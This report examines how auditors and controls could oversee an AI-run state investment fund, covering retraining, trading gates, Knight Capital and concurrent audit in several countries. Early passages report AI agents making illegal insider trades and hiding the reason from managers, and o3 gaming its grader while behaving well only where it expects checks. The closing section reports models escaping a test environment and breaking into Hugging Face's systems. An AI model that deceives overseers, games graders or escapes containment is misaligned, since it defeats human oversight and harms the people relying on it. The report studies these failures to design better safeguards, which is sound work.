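In one of the earliest studies in this area, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) gave an AI agent that managed a simulated portfolio an illegal tip about a coming merger. The agent often bought the shares and hid the reason from its manager. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with seven openly available models under five kinds of pressure, including a high and a low stated risk of being caught. On average, single agents made the illegal trade in 35 percent of runs, and teams of three did so in 68 percent. In 62 percent of all their runs, the teams also kept hiding the reason when a manager asked about it directly.

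These averages combine all five kinds of pressure, so they do not show how much a high risk of detection helped. They do suggest that auditors could not rely on interviewing an AI manager, especially one made up of several agents. Recent models also often consider that they may be being tested, so good behaviour in an experiment may not carry over to real work.

### When the version has gone before the report

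Even an AI manager that cared about audits could not respond to one that came after its removal. A person who has left a job can still be prosecuted or lose their reputation. For example, Brazilian mayors in their second term cannot run for reelection, but prosecutors can still pursue them. Avis and colleagues estimate that raising the chance of an audit by a tenth would cut corruption by 14.6 percent among first-term mayors and by 9.3 percent among second-term mayors. A retired version of an AI manager would not face voters or prosecutors.

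The table compares what a late report could still do about a person who has left with what it could do about a version the fund has replaced. The last column is an inference.

| Effect | A person who has left | A version the fund has replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The person may have feared prosecution or a lost bonus | The version had nothing to lose, though staff and the supplier did |
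| Correction | The successor may not have the same fault | The next version may well share the fault, so correction is still useful |
| Removal | Too late | Too late for the version, but the fund can change supplier |
| Tighter mandate | Binds the successor | Binds every later version |
| Recovery of money | Possible from the person | Possible only from others, such as the supplier |

Faster reports would help only if they came out while the version they described was still in charge. The example fund changes versions every three months, so even a quarterly report would be too late if it were published after a version's last day. If the auditors reported monthly, two weeks after each month ended, the first two reports on each version would come out before it was replaced and would cover two-thirds of its decisions.

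The fund could more easily deter the people around the AI manager. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that courts, contracts and liability still apply to the organisations that run AI agents. The fund could name the person who approved each version of the AI manager and withhold part of that person's bonus until the audit report came out. Gonzalez's results suggest that auditors should also deliver their findings to that person face to face.

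Fear might make staff test a new version more carefully, but it could not help them find a fault their tests could not detect. It might also make them reluctant to tell auditors about problems. The fund could encourage staff to report faults by treating those they report more leniently than those the auditors find.

The fund could withhold part of the supplier's fee in the same way, but it could not expect to recover much of a large loss. If the supplier charged $100 million a year and its contract limited its liability to one year's fee, a fault costing $200 million a day would reach that limit in half a trading day. The threat of losing the contract would probably matter more to the supplier than any repayment.

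A tighter mandate that the fund enforced would bind later versions whether or not audits influenced them. But auditors might not report a January breach until April of the following year, and the ministry might not change the mandate until the January after that. By then, the example fund would have used eight versions. The new limit might also prevent good investments long after the fund had fixed the original fault.

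### Retraining on what auditors find

The fund can correct an AI manager without relying on fear, by changing the system's instructions or data or having the model retrained. Anchor kept committing crimes after 54 punishments, but changing its instruction to create conflict would probably have had much more effect.

Retraining an AI manager has a large advantage over disciplining people, because it changes every decision the model makes from then on. An investment firm whose traders have misunderstood a rule has to teach every one of them, and new recruits may make the same mistake. The fund can also keep the cases in which auditors found a fault and test each new version on them before it takes over. A late report on one version can therefore constrain later versions for years, as long as the fund keeps using those tests.

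A bad correction would spread just as quickly, which is another reason to start each new version with a small share of the fund's money.

Suppose the auditors discover that the AI manager got around the 7 percent ceiling on unlisted real estate by buying companies that owned nothing but an office building. The fund or its supplier could take these purchases from the logs, write variations on them and set out what the AI manager should have done in each case. The model could learn by imitating the correct decisions, or by *reinforcement learning*, in which it makes its own decisions, a *grader* (which may be a program or another AI model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

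After training, the model might stop buying such companies because it has learned to respect the ceiling, or only because it has learned that auditors object to companies that own buildings. Both lessons produce the same decisions in every training case, but they would lead to different decisions if the model came across another way around the ceiling, such as a loan that gave the fund all of a building's rent.

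In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research examined whether OpenAI's o3 model did what its developers wanted or what it thought its grader would reward. They studied the model at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

To separate the two, they trained copies of the model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the task.

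| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version sided with the grader far more often. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the earlier version. An AI manager like this could do very well in audits because it would follow the rules wherever it expected auditors to check. In that sense it would be easy to deter, but it might ignore the mandate wherever it expected no check.

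Højmark and colleagues warn that training such a model against its bad behaviour may only change its beliefs about what earns a reward. They cite earlier research in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations when a model was more aware of its graders. Their main results come from coding tasks and unfinished versions of o3, so a finished model with safety training might behave differently.

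Other evidence is more encouraging. Onyame and colleagues trained their models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. The share of team runs with an illegal trade fell from 68 to 37 percent, and the share with a misleading report from 62 to 32 percent. In another method, a small model trained for honesty guided a larger one as it wrote its answers. Among teams given ethical instructions and put under the most severe pressure, this cut the rate of continued deception from 80 to 3 percent. The models, which included Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, were much weaker than the best current ones, and 37 percent would still be far too high for a public fund. But the results show that training can improve behaviour in situations it did not cover.

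A fund could check what its AI manager had learned by leaving one kind of breach out of the training. For example, it might train the model on companies that own buildings and then test it on loans that pay out rent. Holding back a few random company cases would be less useful because they would closely resemble the training cases.

The fund could also adapt the method that Højmark and colleagues used. One copy of the model would learn from documents in which auditors cared about the mandate, and another from documents in which they cared only about returns. If both copies made similar decisions, the AI manager would probably not be basing its decisions on what it thought auditors wanted. The fund would need the supplier's help if it could not train the model itself.

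Continuous auditing could make retraining riskier. Fewer than 1% of the example fund's daily alarms concerned a real fault, so an AI manager trained to avoid alarms would mostly learn to avoid unusual transactions, including good ones. It might also learn which faults the checks missed. The fund would do better to train only on findings that auditors had investigated, and to keep some checks out of the training.

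## Controls that stop a decision before the auditor sees it

A *gate* is a control that can block, hold or stop a decision before it takes full effect, such as a program that rejects any order above a set size. An automated check may detect a bad decision within seconds, but the fund will keep losing money until something stops the decision. Retraining the AI manager or tightening its mandate can improve its later decisions but doesn't affect one it is already carrying out.

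### Where the time goes after an alarm

The time from the start of a fault to its end has four parts:

total delay = detection + investigation + authority + execution

Detection ends when a check raises an alarm. Investigators then find out whether the fault is real, someone with the authority to stop the AI manager decides to do so, and staff carry out that decision by cancelling orders or restoring an earlier version.

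The $200 million fault described earlier costs the example fund $25 million an hour over an eight-hour trading day. The table compares two ways of handling it, using assumed times for each step.

| Step | Investigate, then stop | Loss | Stop, then investigate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 minute | $0.4 million | 1 minute | $0.4 million |
| Investigation | 4 hours | $100 million | 4 hours, after the stop | None |
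| Authority | 8 hours, until a committee meets | $200 million | None, because the committee agreed the rule in advance | None |
| Execution | 1 hour | $25 million | 1 minute | $0.4 million |
| Total | 13 hours | $325 million | 2 minutes of faulty trading | $0.8 million |

Raising the alarm in one second instead of a minute would save only $0.4 million. Letting a duty officer stop the AI manager within 15 minutes, without waiting for the committee, would save $194 million. An automatic gate would save even more because trading would be paused during the investigation.

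### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. It lost more than $460 million in one morning because of a software fault. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the fault in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in SMARS, a program that split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. SMARS still contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares of an order had been traded. Without that count, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete, but Knight did not retest it after the move.

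In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS to handle small investors' orders under a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight copied the code to SMARS's eight servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

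At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's internal systems began e-mailing staff about an error it described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares. By the end, Knight held $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading.

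The main problem was an unenforced limit, not slow detection. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automated control enforced that limit and the monitoring screen did not display it. If all the unwanted positions went into that account and grew at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit in about a second.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, and new orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

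A yearly audit could hardly have caught the missed server, because the mistake was only days old. But it could have found older weaknesses, such as the unused code and a monitoring tool that could not block orders. In its own reviews, Knight had mostly listed its controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. After leftover test data cost the firm nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, it fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

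A continuous audit could have compared the code on all eight servers every night and reported the one that differed. It could also have treated the e-mails as exceptions, which would have given staff almost an hour and a half to act. Once the market opened, another alarm would have added little to what senior staff could already see.

A gate could have compared the child orders leaving SMARS with the parent orders entering it and blocked any excess, even if nobody knew the cause. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for SMARS.

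A fund that changed its AI manager every three months would run similar risks at each changeover. Some computers might still be running the old version, and switching back to that version in an emergency could fail if other software had changed since. The fund would do well to rehearse switching back before an emergency.

### How trading law combines fast and slow checks

When Knight failed, it was already subject to the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, which required automatic gates. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

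Knight's chief executive signed such a certificate in March 2012 without noticing that, because of a drafting error, it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading cover more stages. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires investment firms to have a *kill functionality* that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders. It also requires *execution throttles*, which disable a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person switches it back on.

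| When | US market access rule | EU algorithmic trading rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before a system starts trading | No separate stage | Testing, approval by a designated person, and limits on orders and positions |
| Before each order | Automatic credit, capital, price and size limits | Automatic price, size and message limits, and execution throttles |
| During trading | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Alerts within five seconds and a kill functionality |
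| By the next day | No set deadline | Alerts about possible market manipulation |
| Every year | Review, with the chief executive's certificate | Self-assessment by risk staff, audited by internal audit and approved by senior management |

According to the companion rules for exchanges, on EUR-Lex, alerts must be almost instantaneous to be effective. At Knight's average rate, an alert five seconds after the fault began would still have come after about 7,400 trades and a loss of roughly $850,000, so the limits applied before each order remain necessary.

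In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explained how it expects firms to apply these rules in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The briefing distinguishes *hard blocks*, which traders cannot override themselves, from *soft blocks*, which warn a trader who may then go ahead. Hard blocks are compulsory. ESMA also expects firms to add up the child orders from each parent order, so that splitting an order cannot get it past a limit.

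ESMA's briefing warns that many small recalibrations of an AI model can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. It says firms should consider new tests after changes such as retraining, and national regulators should examine how firms cover AI in their yearly self-assessments. Trading counts as algorithmic if a computer chooses an order's timing, price or quantity, even when a person has to approve the order. Using a tool that only suggests investments to a trader does not count, provided the execution isn't algorithmic either.

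American supervisors have been less specific about AI. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, says its existing rules apply to any technology. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority, or reason in ways that are hard to trace. It suggests that brokers consider where a person should review an agent's work and how to restrict what the agent can do.

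The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, may change slightly. In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing a separate rule that protects the best quoted prices, which would require conforming amendments to Rule 15c3-5, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026). The amendments would probably leave the requirements for limits and yearly reviews intact, and the SEC does not appear to have adopted the proposal yet.

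The US rule applies to brokers, so it would protect the example fund only through its brokers. If the fund divided its orders among 20 brokers, each might see nothing unusual even though the total was far too large. The fund would need its own gate to add up all its orders.

### Decisions that are hard to undo

Limits on price and size suit a fund's purchases of widely traded shares, because the fund can reverse most mistakes cheaply. If selling costs 0.1 percent, undoing a mistaken $10 million purchase costs $10,000. The cost of reversing a purchase depends on its size as well as the type of asset, since selling $10 billion of the same shares quickly could push the price down a long way.

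Some state funds own whole companies. If an AI manager at one of these funds mistakenly sold a company for $5 billion, the buyer might refuse to sell it back or demand 30 percent more, which would cost the fund $1.5 billion. Closing a factory can be even harder to reverse, because skilled staff find other jobs and customers find other suppliers.

For decisions like these, a fund could impose a *holding period*, a fixed wait between the decision and its taking effect. A simple test of whether the wait is worthwhile is:

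*p* × *q* × *L* > *W*

Here *p* is the chance the decision is wrong, *q* is the chance a review would catch the error in time, *L* is the cost of undoing the decision later, and *W* is the cost of waiting. Suppose 5 percent of decisions are wrong and reviewers catch half of them. For the company, the expected saving is 0.05 × 0.5 × $1.5 billion, or $37.5 million, so a wait that cost $10 million would be worth it. For the $10 million of shares, the expected saving is $250, and almost any delay would cost more.

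The holding period must be long enough for people to investigate and decide, which for the sale of a company could take weeks. During that time the buyer might withdraw or news of the sale might leak. The fund must also decide what happens if nobody responds. If the sale goes ahead by default, overworked reviewers may let every sale through. If it needs their approval, people make the final decision and the system is no longer acting as an AI manager for that kind of sale.

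*Staged release* divides a decision into steps and checks the results before each new one. Before closing a whole factory, its owner could stop one production line and keep the staff and machines for three months to see whether the expected savings appeared. A fund can stage the release of a new version of an AI manager by starting it with a small share of the fund's money. EU rules already require firms to set cautious limits when they introduce a trading algorithm.

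Limiting a new version to a small share of the money at first can prevent large losses. The fault that loses $200 million a day would cost the example fund $4.4 billion in the 22 trading days it took to stand out in the returns. If the new version managed only 1 percent of the money and its returns strayed from the index by the same percentage as at full scale, the fault would stand out just as soon but cost $44 million. However, a 22-day trial would take up about a third of the version's three months in charge, and some faults appear only at full scale, such as orders so large that they move prices.

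Each stage of a release also has to test the new code on real cases. Knight released its new code in stages, but the programme that used it did not start until 1 August, so the code had no orders from that programme to process in the earlier stages.

An AI manager could also reach an irreversible result through small steps, for example by cutting a factory's maintenance budget a little each month until the factory had to close. A gate would have to add up the cuts, as ESMA expects firms to do with child orders.

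### What gates cost

A gate that holds a sound order may make the fund miss a good price. If the example fund's gate wrongly held 0.1 percent of its 1,900 daily trades, it would delay about two a day. A one-hour hold on a $20 million purchase would cost $100,000 if the price rose 0.5 percent during the hold. But the price could just as easily fall, so holds cost money on average only if the AI manager is good at predicting prices an hour ahead. Wrongful holds would therefore matter more to a fast trading strategy than to a fund that keeps shares for years.

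Stopping the whole AI manager by mistake is more expensive, particularly if the stop interrupts a set of linked trades. Suppose the example fund is moving $1 billion from bonds to shares, and a gate stops it after it has sold the bonds. If shares rise 1 percent before trading resumes, the fund misses a $10 million gain. Kill functionality cannot repair this, because it only cancels orders that have not yet gone through. EU rules therefore require firms to plan how to manage open orders and positions after a shutdown.

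If a wrong stop costs $10 million and a correct one saves about $325 million, as in the first table, stopping is worthwhile when the alarm has at least a 3 percent chance of being real. In the earlier example, only 0.9 percent of alarms from a single automated check were real, compared with 7.5 percent when two checks with some shared errors agreed. The fund could therefore hold one order after a single alarm and stop all trading only when both checks agreed. Most faults would cost far less than $200 million a day, though, so the fund should demand stronger evidence before it stops all trading.

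Gates can also harm the market when many funds use similar ones. Suppose several funds have limits that force them to sell shares as prices fall, and every 1 percent fall triggers enough selling to push prices down another 0.5 percent. An initial fall of 2 percent then grows to 4 percent (2 + 1 + 0.5 + …). If each 1 percent fall led to another 0.9 percent, the total would be 20 percent. Funds that used the same AI model would be more likely to reach their limits together.

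A gate that only blocks new orders does not add to the selling, but it can remove buyers when the market needs them. It is still the safer automatic response, and staff can then decide whether the fund should sell anything. EU rules require firms to be able to shut down a trading algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions.

### Who should operate the gate

Auditors are independent of the AI manager and already receive its exceptions, but if they operated a fund's gates they would in effect join its management, because whoever operates a gate decides which investments go ahead. If an auditor released the $5 billion sale of a company and the price turned out to be much too low, the auditor would have to judge their own decision in that year's audit report. Refusing the sale would also be an investment decision, and so would setting the gate's limits, because they determine how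 much risk the fund can take.

Trading law assigns these jobs to different people. The US rule puts a broker's financial limits under the broker's own direct and exclusive control. In the EU, both the trader and an independent risk function monitor trading, and internal audit examines the yearly self-assessment. ESMA adds that the risk function must not report to the trader, and that the head of a trading desk does not count as independent of the desk. At a fund with an AI manager, the risk department could operate the gates, and neither the supplier nor the staff who run the AI manager could change the limits. ESMA also wants firms to be able to suspend an outside supplier's algorithm without the supplier's consent, and an AI-run fund would need to secure that right in its contract.

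The auditors could then test the gates by sending dummy orders above each limit and timing a rehearsed shutdown from the first alarm to the last cancelled order. They should also examine every case in which someone raised a limit or released a blocked order. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists brokers' failures to get approval for limit changes during the day, to record the reasons, and to restore temporary limits to their old values. An auditor might find that the example fund's staff had doubled a limit for one large trade in March and had still not lowered it in June.

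## Auditing while decisions are being made, and staying independent

Auditors who can block a decision become part of management, but they can instead comment while the decision is still open and leave the choice to the managers. In a *concurrent audit*, human or automated auditors examine a programme or transaction while it is under way. Several countries have given their public audit offices the power to do this, and Indian banks have long used concurrent auditors. All of these auditors were checking decisions made by people, so any lesson for an AI-run fund is an inference.

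### Advice that the auditor later has to judge

The main objection to concurrent audit is that the auditor becomes partly responsible for the decision. Suppose the example fund's AI manager proposes to buy a port for $3 billion. The auditors warn that the proposal assumes too much growth in traffic, so the AI manager lowers its offer and the fund buys the port for $2.7 billion. Three years later, traffic has fallen and the port is worth $2 billion. A performance auditor should now ask whether the fund ought to have bought it at all. If the same auditors do this review, criticising the purchase means criticising their own advice. Accountants call this a *self-review threat*.

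Auditors' silence can also be taken as approval. If the auditors were sent 40 proposals and commented on five, the fund's managers could later argue that the auditors had found nothing wrong with the other 35, even if nobody had had time to read them.

Supporters of concurrent audit reply that warnings need not be binding, so managers remain responsible for their decisions. They add that a separate team in the audit office, or a different organisation, can do the later audit.

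Colombia's constitution limits what auditors may do while decisions are being made. González Zapata and Mosquera (2020), in *Del control previo y perceptivo al posterior y preventivo*, trace the country's move in 1991 from checks before spending to selective audits afterwards, and explain why audit bodies later complained about the limits of that system. Congreso de Colombia's *Acto Legislativo 04 de 2019* (2019) added preventive and concurrent control, in which auditors follow the use of public money in real time. Under the act, this control must not become joint management. Auditors may issue non-binding warnings only in exceptional cases, and they may not judge whether a decision is expedient.

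Opponents argued that the 1991 system had protected the separation of powers by keeping auditors out of decisions. In May 2020, Colombia's Constitutional Court upheld the reform allowing concurrent control, finding that it did not replace that principle, according to the court's *Comunicado No. 19* (2020). The ruling did not settle how well concurrent control works. Cruzado, León and colleagues (2026), in *Control Concurrente en la Inversión Pública*, cite a 2021 OECD report that placed Colombia's system at an early stage.

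### Peru: thousands of audits a year

Peru has used concurrent audit on a much larger scale. Its public audit office, the Contraloría, started with a pilot in 2017, during reconstruction after floods, and now covers public investment projects above 5 million soles (roughly $1.4 million). Auditors examine a project at chosen milestones, with up to two working days to plan and up to five to examine each one. The body in charge of the project then has 45 days to correct any problems they found. The Contraloría completed 8,135 of these audits in 2023 and more than 16,000 in 2024.

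The Contraloría's own study covered about 1,900 projects from 2018 to 2023. According to La Cámara's *Roberto De La Tore*, the Contraloría credited concurrent audit with saving 3.8 billion soles and raising financial progress, the share of a project's cost already spent, by 29.2 percentage points.

Cruzado and colleagues, at the Institute of Peruvian Studies, found more mixed results. They matched 3,863 projects that had at least one concurrent audit report with similar ones among 67,382 that had none. Financial progress was about five points higher in audited national projects, seven in regional ones and 34 in local ones. But among projects above 10.5 million soles, the audited ones had gone further over their approved costs, which is hard to reconcile with the savings the Contraloría reported.

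Cruzado and colleagues do not claim the audits caused either difference. A project has to be under way before auditors can visit a milestone, so the audited group may contain fewer projects that never started. Spending more of the budget also doesn't mean the work was good.

Officials at the audited bodies complained that reports often came after the milestone, when builders could no longer correct a fault without delay or extra cost. In some regional and local bodies, up to a third of the technical staff worked on answering the auditors. Officials also thought that many auditors knew little about investment projects and recorded deviations that posed no real risk. Lateness is a serious fault in an audit that is meant to report early, even though people who dislike being audited might well make such complaints.

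Part of the problem may be how Peru pays for the audits. Each body transfers 0.6 percent of a project's value directly to the Contraloría, down from as much as 2 percent at first. This protects the auditors' budget from politicians, but some interviewees thought it had encouraged the office to measure its productivity by the number of reports. A fund that paid its auditors per exception would create a similar incentive, and software can produce an almost unlimited number of exceptions.

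Cruzado and colleagues recommend concentrating concurrent audit on complex projects and their riskiest milestones, with lighter checks elsewhere.

### Italy: a panel that lost most of its work

Italy's public audit office, the Court of Auditors, set up a concurrent-control panel in November 2021. The panel checked about once a quarter whether large government programmes were keeping to their timetables and interim targets. It could recommend changes and, in serious cases, refer a manager's conduct to the responsible administration, which decided whether to act.

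The panel adopted 31 decisions in 2023, according to the Corte dei conti's *Relazione sull'esito del controllo concomitante sui principali piani, programmi e progetti* (2024). Of these, 21 made recommendations and 10 confirmed that an administration had corrected earlier problems, with six doing both. Only one found serious irregularities.

Some corrections came quickly. In October 2022 the panel made recommendations on a €300 million programme for school sports facilities. Twelve weeks later it confirmed that the education ministry had responded, including by giving final approval to 442 projects. The ministry also had European deadlines to meet, so it might have approved them anyway.

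Even this panel could begin its review after the important choices had been made. When it examined a €2 billion water programme in April 2023, it found that the ministry had chosen some projects badly. Some did not belong in the programme, and others needed up to twice their original budget. The quarterly checks could only speed up work on projects the ministry had already selected.

Most of the projects the panel examined belonged to Italy's EU-funded recovery plan. In June 2023, parliament removed that plan and the national investment plan that accompanied it from the panel's remit. The panel had intended to examine 42 projects under the two plans in the first half of the year. For the second half, it scheduled nine projects, all paid for from other funds.

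Grieco (2023), a researcher in EU law, describes the considerable argument this change caused. The government and the Court of Auditors had been disputing it in public, and Domani's *L'eliminazione del controllo concomitante sotto il faro della Commissione europea* discusses whether Italy could still guarantee the effective internal controls that EU rules require. According to L'Indipendente's *Controlli sul PNRR e scudo erariale* (2023), the court continued to report to parliament on the recovery plan every six months.

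Only the slower audit survived. This is a single episode, but auditors who comment on decisions still being made are more likely to annoy a government than those who report afterward. A state that wanted concurrent audits of an AI-run fund to last might need to protect them more strongly than Italy's ordinary law did. Colombia's system would be harder to abolish because it is in the constitution.

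### South Africa: quick findings, slow repairs

In May 2020 South Africa's public audit office began a real-time audit of 16 pandemic programmes, which had 148 billion rand of a 500 billion rand relief package. The president had asked for the audit, according to AFROSAI-E's *SAI South Africa publishes special report on governments' Covid-19 spending*. Financial auditors worked with specialists in fraud and information technology, and told the responsible officials about problems while the spending continued.

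The Auditor-General of South Africa published its first findings on 2 September 2020 and followed them up in its *Second special report on the financial management of government's Covid-19 initiatives*. Of the bodies with reported shortcomings, 37 percent had carried out every action they had promised, and the rest had done at least part. Even a real-time audit needs later transactions to show whether a correction worked, and most of the transactions in the second report happened before these corrections, so the auditors could not yet tell whether they had worked.

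The office used the same method after floods in two provinces in 2022. The Auditor-General of South Africa's *Real-Time Audit Flood Relief Funds* (2023) cites some bodies for good practice because they withheld payment for poor work, which is easier than recovering the money later. But many earlier findings had not been resolved. The eThekwini municipality, which includes Durban, had promised in August 2022 to improve its water tanker deliveries. When the auditors followed up, some communities still did not have enough clean water, and the municipality had not fully assessed what people needed.

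Municipalities in one of the provinces, KwaZulu-Natal, had spent only 4 percent of their 5.8 billion rand for flood repairs by the end of May 2023. The auditors blamed weak controls, poor coordination and a lack of capacity, none of which a faster report could fix. A fund might correct its AI manager's instructions within hours of a finding, but adding a new data system or more specialists would probably take as long as in any other organisation.

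### Indian banks and the Punjab National Bank fraud

In Indian banks, concurrent auditors check ordinary transactions as well as large projects. The central bank's guidelines, *Concurrent Audit System* (Reserve Bank of India, 2019), give the aim as "shortening the interval between a transaction and its independent examination". The auditors may be bank staff or outside accountants, but staff must be independent of the branch they examine. Nobody may audit the same branch for more than three years. Branches correct small errors on the spot. The auditors report serious ones to head office immediately, and the board's audit committee receives a review every quarter.

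The central bank issued these guidelines after a fraud that an earlier version of the system had failed to stop. In 2018 the state-controlled Punjab National Bank alleged that a deputy manager at one Mumbai branch had issued false credit guarantees for years, letting two jewellery groups borrow from banks abroad. The central bank put the amount at $1.77 billion in *RBI's statement on fraud in Punjab National Bank*. The deputy manager's lawyer said his client was not guilty, and the men who controlled the jewellery groups denied wrongdoing.

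Onmanorama's *Lapses at many levels of bank led to huge PNB fraud* (2018) reports what the bank's own investigators found. The branch's deputy manager authorised more than 1,200 guarantees over SWIFT, the messaging network between banks, without entering them in the bank's internal software. The two systems were not connected, so the branch was supposed to compare them by hand every day. The investigators thought this one check would have exposed the fraud at the start. In 2017 the regional office received only two of the branch's 12 monthly reports on these comparisons, yet certified that the branch was following the rules. Inspectors visited ten times between 2010 and 2017 and reported nothing adverse.

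Concurrent auditors were also supposed to check every SWIFT transaction daily, according to Onmanorama's *PNB Fraud* (2018). A former central bank official said that such auditors sometimes signed, without checking, whatever the branch gave them. Police arrested two internal auditors who had worked alongside the deputy manager, although an arrest does not prove that either took part in the fraud.

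The bank used 18 outside audit firms in seven years, and none had enough time to get to know its operations. One auditor asked why a jeweller was getting so much credit, and said that executives told him to let it go.

Even the most careful daily check of the bank's internal software would have missed the guarantees, because they were never recorded there. Auditors of an AI-run fund would likewise need records from brokers and custodian banks to find trades that the fund had never recorded.

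### How well the replies hold up

A non-binding warning leaves the decision with the managers, but it is harder to refuse when it comes from someone who may later investigate them. Cruzado and colleagues are inconsistent on whether Peru's reports are binding, but they found that many went unanswered because ignoring one brought no immediate penalty. Officials still experienced the system as punitive, perhaps because the Contraloría also audits finished projects.

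An AI manager's instructions or training might lead it to treat every comment from an auditor as an order, in which case the auditor would in practice be choosing investments. The fund could avoid this by sending the auditor's warnings to the staff who supervise the AI manager and requiring them to accept or reject each one in writing, with a reason.

Using separate teams partly protects auditors' independence. Italy's panel was distinct from the rest of the Court of Auditors, so other auditors could examine the same programme later without having to defend their own recommendations. They would still be criticising colleagues, though, and the institution's reputation would depend on both teams' work. South Africa's audit office has the same problem because it follows up its real-time findings in its own yearly audits.

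Other organisations also looked at the Indian banks' transactions. Outside auditors visited the Mumbai branch every quarter, and the central bank inspected the bank every year. But the central bank had largely stopped visiting branches and relied on data from head office. A second auditor adds little if it accepts the same incomplete evidence as the first.

For an AI-run fund, internal audit could comment on pending decisions, and the public audit office could judge them afterwards using evidence it had collected itself. Internal audit could also limit its comments to whether the AI manager had followed the rules, as Colombia's reform requires of its auditors. In the port case, it could report that the proposal lacked an independent traffic forecast without suggesting that $2.7 billion was a good price. It would then have much less advice to defend when the port lost value.

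### Auditors who build the checks they use

Internal auditors can also end up reviewing their own work when they help management build a continuous auditing system and then rely on it. Dereck Barr-Pulliam, a former internal auditor at FedEx, tested how this affects auditors' judgment and described the experiment for the Wisconsin School of Business.

He gave 188 internal auditors, with an average of 12 years' experience, a written case about a divisional vice president at a manufacturing company who could earn an annual bonus by manipulating the mid-year accounts. Auditing was continuous in some versions and periodic in others. The internal audit department either kept its auditing separate from its consulting work, such as developing systems for management, or combined the two. Participants judged how likely the vice president was to manipulate the figures and how likely the auditor was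 to report it.

They thought manipulation was least likely, and the auditor more likely to report it, when auditing was continuous and the roles were separate. The effect on reporting was stronger for manipulation through real activity, such as cutting spending, than for manipulation through an accounting estimate, such as how many customers would fail to pay.

The participants read a story and did not search data, so the experiment does not show that continuous auditing finds more manipulation. It is unclear whether their lower suspicion was justified. A vice president under constant observation might behave better, or the auditors might have trusted the technology too much. The result still gives a fund some reason to have one team build the automated checks on its AI manager and another team report the findings. The benefit might be smaller for an AI manager's valuations of buildings,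 because these are estimates.

### Auditors who work on the premises

Some regulators keep inspectors inside the organisations they supervise. American bank regulators assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. These examiners and inspectors can watch daily work, read internal documents and question staff without waiting for a formal audit, but the bank or plant still makes its own decisions.

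The nuclear regulator publishes its inspection reports, while bank examiners' reports are normally confidential, so outsiders find it harder to tell whether bank examiners have become too lenient. Being close to a bank also doesn't guarantee that examiners will act firmly. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

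Charnock and colleagues cite banking and nuclear power as precedents for *embedded assessments* of AI companies. Independent evaluators, usually working in the company's offices, would have roughly the same access as an employee to its systems, staff and documents. Two pilots took place in 2026. In March, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks. In July and August, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

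The OpenAI investigation shows that evaluators can be on site without having full access. The evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at important infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's promise is for a continuing arrangement. These commitments are voluntary, whereas a public audit office often has a legal right to a state fund's records.

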